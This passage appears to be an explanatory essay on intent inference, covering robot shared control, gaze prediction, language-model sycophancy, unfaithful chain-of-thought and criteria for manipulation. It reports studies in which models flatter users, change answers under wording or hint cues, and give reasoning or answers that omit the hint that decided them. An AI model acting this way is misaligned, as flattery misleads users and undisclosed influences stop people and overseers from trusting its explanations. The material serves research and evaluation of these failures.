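The number α sets how much the robot takes over, and it usually rises with the robot's confidence. This help makes up for a clumsy joystick or a shaky hand, because the person only has to indicate the rough direction.

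A robot that guesses the wrong goal can work against the person. Suppose α, the robot's share of control, is 0.6. If the person pushes right at 10 centimetres a second while the robot heads left towards the cup at the same speed, the arm moves left at 2 centimetres a second. Pushing right is also evidence that the person wants the bottle. But if the robot already gives the cup a 90% probability, it needs two such pushes to return to even odds and a third to favour the bottle, and meanwhile the person sees that the arm isn't following their input.

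In *A policy-blending formalism for shared control* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from tests with users that how much a robot takes over should depend on its confidence and on the particular user. A robot can also avoid committing to one goal too early. If a cup and a bottle stand close together, it can move towards both until the person's input shows which one they want. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell tested such a method in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). People finished tasks faster and with less input than when the robot predicted one goal and blended its movement with theirs. Their opinions were mixed, however, because some felt they had given up control for speed.

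Gaze gives a machine earlier information than movement does, because people tend to look at an object before they reach for it or ask for it. In *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration*, Huang, Andrist and colleagues (2015) recorded people asking a partner for sandwich ingredients. Software that used only their gaze predicted 76% of the requests, about 1.8 seconds before they spoke. In a later experiment by Huang and Mutlu, a robot that started moving based on such predictions was on average 2.5 seconds faster than one that waited for the request.

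At 76% accuracy, almost one prediction in four is wrong. People look at things for many reasons, including to rule them out. A robot can reasonably start reaching for an ingredient based on a prediction, since it can easily turn back, but it should wait for the spoken request before pouring anything into the bowl.

### When a language model takes the hint

People also reveal what they want by how they phrase a question, and language models respond to it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user regardless of merit. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured how small changes in wording affect agreement. He asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and allowed only "yes" or "no" answers. He asked about each option in turn so that any bias a model had toward one option would cancel out.

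| Wording | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 41% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 68% |
| "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" | About 72% |

Many newer models agreed less often when the user added "right?", but those that resisted it most clearly still agreed at least as often as usual when the user stated the same preference in a separate sentence. For one of them, GPT-5.6-Luna, agreement fell by 28 points with "right?" and rose by 48 with "I've settled on Luna". Parikh concludes that the models react to the form of the question. Developers who test for sycophancy with only one phrase could therefore believe they had fixed it when users could still trigger it with other wording.

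Agreement is not always a fault in these questions. If someone has settled on Luna, that is evidence that Luna suits them better. "Maybe?" also weakens the claim, so a model could fairly say yes to both names. Questions with a correct answer give a cleaner test, because a user's wrong opinion should not change the answer.

The rate at which models change their answers is hard to interpret. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that it depends both on how much a model is swayed and on how firmly it held its answer. Suppose a user's objection cuts the odds a model gives its answer to a third of what they were. A model that was 60% sure drops to 33% and changes its answer, while one that was 95% sure drops to 86% and keeps it, even though both gave the objection the same weight. A newer model that changes its answer less often may therefore just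 be more confident.

Users could correct for this influence if models disclosed it. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may not mention the cue that changed the answer. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's supposed opinion. When a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

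Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. All the hints pointed to a wrong answer. Across 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, though the rate depended on the hint:

| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
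| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data label gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% |

Young's overall acknowledgement rate is much higher than those of Chen and colleagues. Even for the same model, DeepSeek-R1, he found 74.8% where they had found 39%. His hints were more explicit, which may have made models more likely to mention them. The rate also depends on what counts as acknowledgement. For the figures in the table, an AI judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Another method, which counted almost any mention, gave a rate of 97.3% for the professor's opinion. Models seem to have mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often without making clear that his opinion had determined their answer.

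Someone who reads only the final answer learns even less about the hints. A rough keyword count found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned them in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave something out and still be accurate in what it includes. They had three small models write many explanations for each question. With a professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. With hints in the data labels, writing more explanations did little to raise that chance. They also found that reasoning that never mentioned a hint could still carry part of its effect on the answer.

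This is a good reason not to call every omission false reasoning, but it is less helpful to a person deciding whether to rely on the answer. That person usually sees one explanation, and if it does not mention the professor, they cannot tell that the model has only passed on someone's opinion.

### When a cue becomes manipulation

Any noticeable cue changes what people do, so influence alone cannot make a cue manipulative. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several criteria:

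- **Hidden intent:** Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people decide.
- **Bypassed reasoning:** Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect.
- **Interests not shared:** The influence serves whoever designed it at the expense of the person it works on. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) include both incentives and harm among the factors they discuss in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*.

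Hidden intent, bypassed reasoning or conflicting interests alone are not enough to make influence manipulative. Friends who plan a surprise party hide their intent. A flashing brake light works before the driver behind has time to reason. A car dealer wants a higher price than the buyer does, but can argue for it openly. The case for calling something manipulation becomes strong when these criteria occur together.

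An app asks whether it may sell a user's location data. The "Allow" button is large, bright and already selected, while "Refuse" is in small grey type. The user can see both buttons but may not realise that the company chose the colours to get more people to agree. The design works best on people who don't stop to think, and the company profits from a choice that many of them would reject if they did. The design therefore meets all three criteria for manipulation to some degree. An office printer set to print double-sided by default also preselects an option, but most people would not call it manipulative, mainly because they share the aim of saving paper.

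Thaler and Sunstein defended such defaults in *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as something that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives, and that people can easily avoid. They argue that designers cannot avoid influencing people, since some button has to come first and some setting has to apply if the user does nothing. They conclude that designers should choose the arrangement that leaves people better off by their own judgement.

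Some nudges work even when people know about them. In *Warning: You Are about to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in hypothetical instructions for their end-of-life care. The preselected options influenced even those who had been told about them. This suggests that nudges need not deceive people, but it is less reassuring about reasoning, since people who knew about the influence did not correct for it. Some default may be unavoidable, but that does not justify any particular one. The app's designers had to put the buttons somewhere, but they did not have to make "Refuse" hard to read.

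An assistant can steer people by flattering them, even if nobody intended it to, because a model can pick up flattery if its training rewards answers that users like. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the actions involved deception or harm. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it. According to a 2025 preprint of the study, the sycophantic AI was also less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, so it affected people's reasoning by leaving out something they needed to consider.

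Participants trusted the flattering version more and were more inclined to use it again. As the Associated Press (2026) reported, this gives companies a reason to keep the harmful behaviour. A company that knows this and keeps the flattery can no longer say that the effect was unintended.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found less harm than many people expected. They gave 1,500 participants decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and asked which way they were leaning. Some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together when they talked to the AI than when they had no AI. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to drive participants with opposite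 leanings further apart.

The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering AI with one that did not flatter, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no AI. A flattering adviser can be worse than an honest one but better than none if it gives users facts they did not have. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that making the AI more sycophantic weakened the convergence. Convergence does not prove that people chose better, since an adviser could lead everyone to the same mistake. But in tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary AI were slightly more accurate.

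They also found a limit to the commercial incentive to flatter users. Users rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable, and 102 other models showed no trend towards more sycophancy. Companies may already be close to the amount of flattery that users like best.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, so they still take in the information. If so, disclosing an assistant's bias could protect people better than disclosing a default did in the medical experiment. Disclosure would matter most for people with little experience of AI, who may not know how much to discount. Consistent with this explanation, participants who used AI less than once a week moved away from their initial leaning less than regular users did, although the two groups may differ in other ways.
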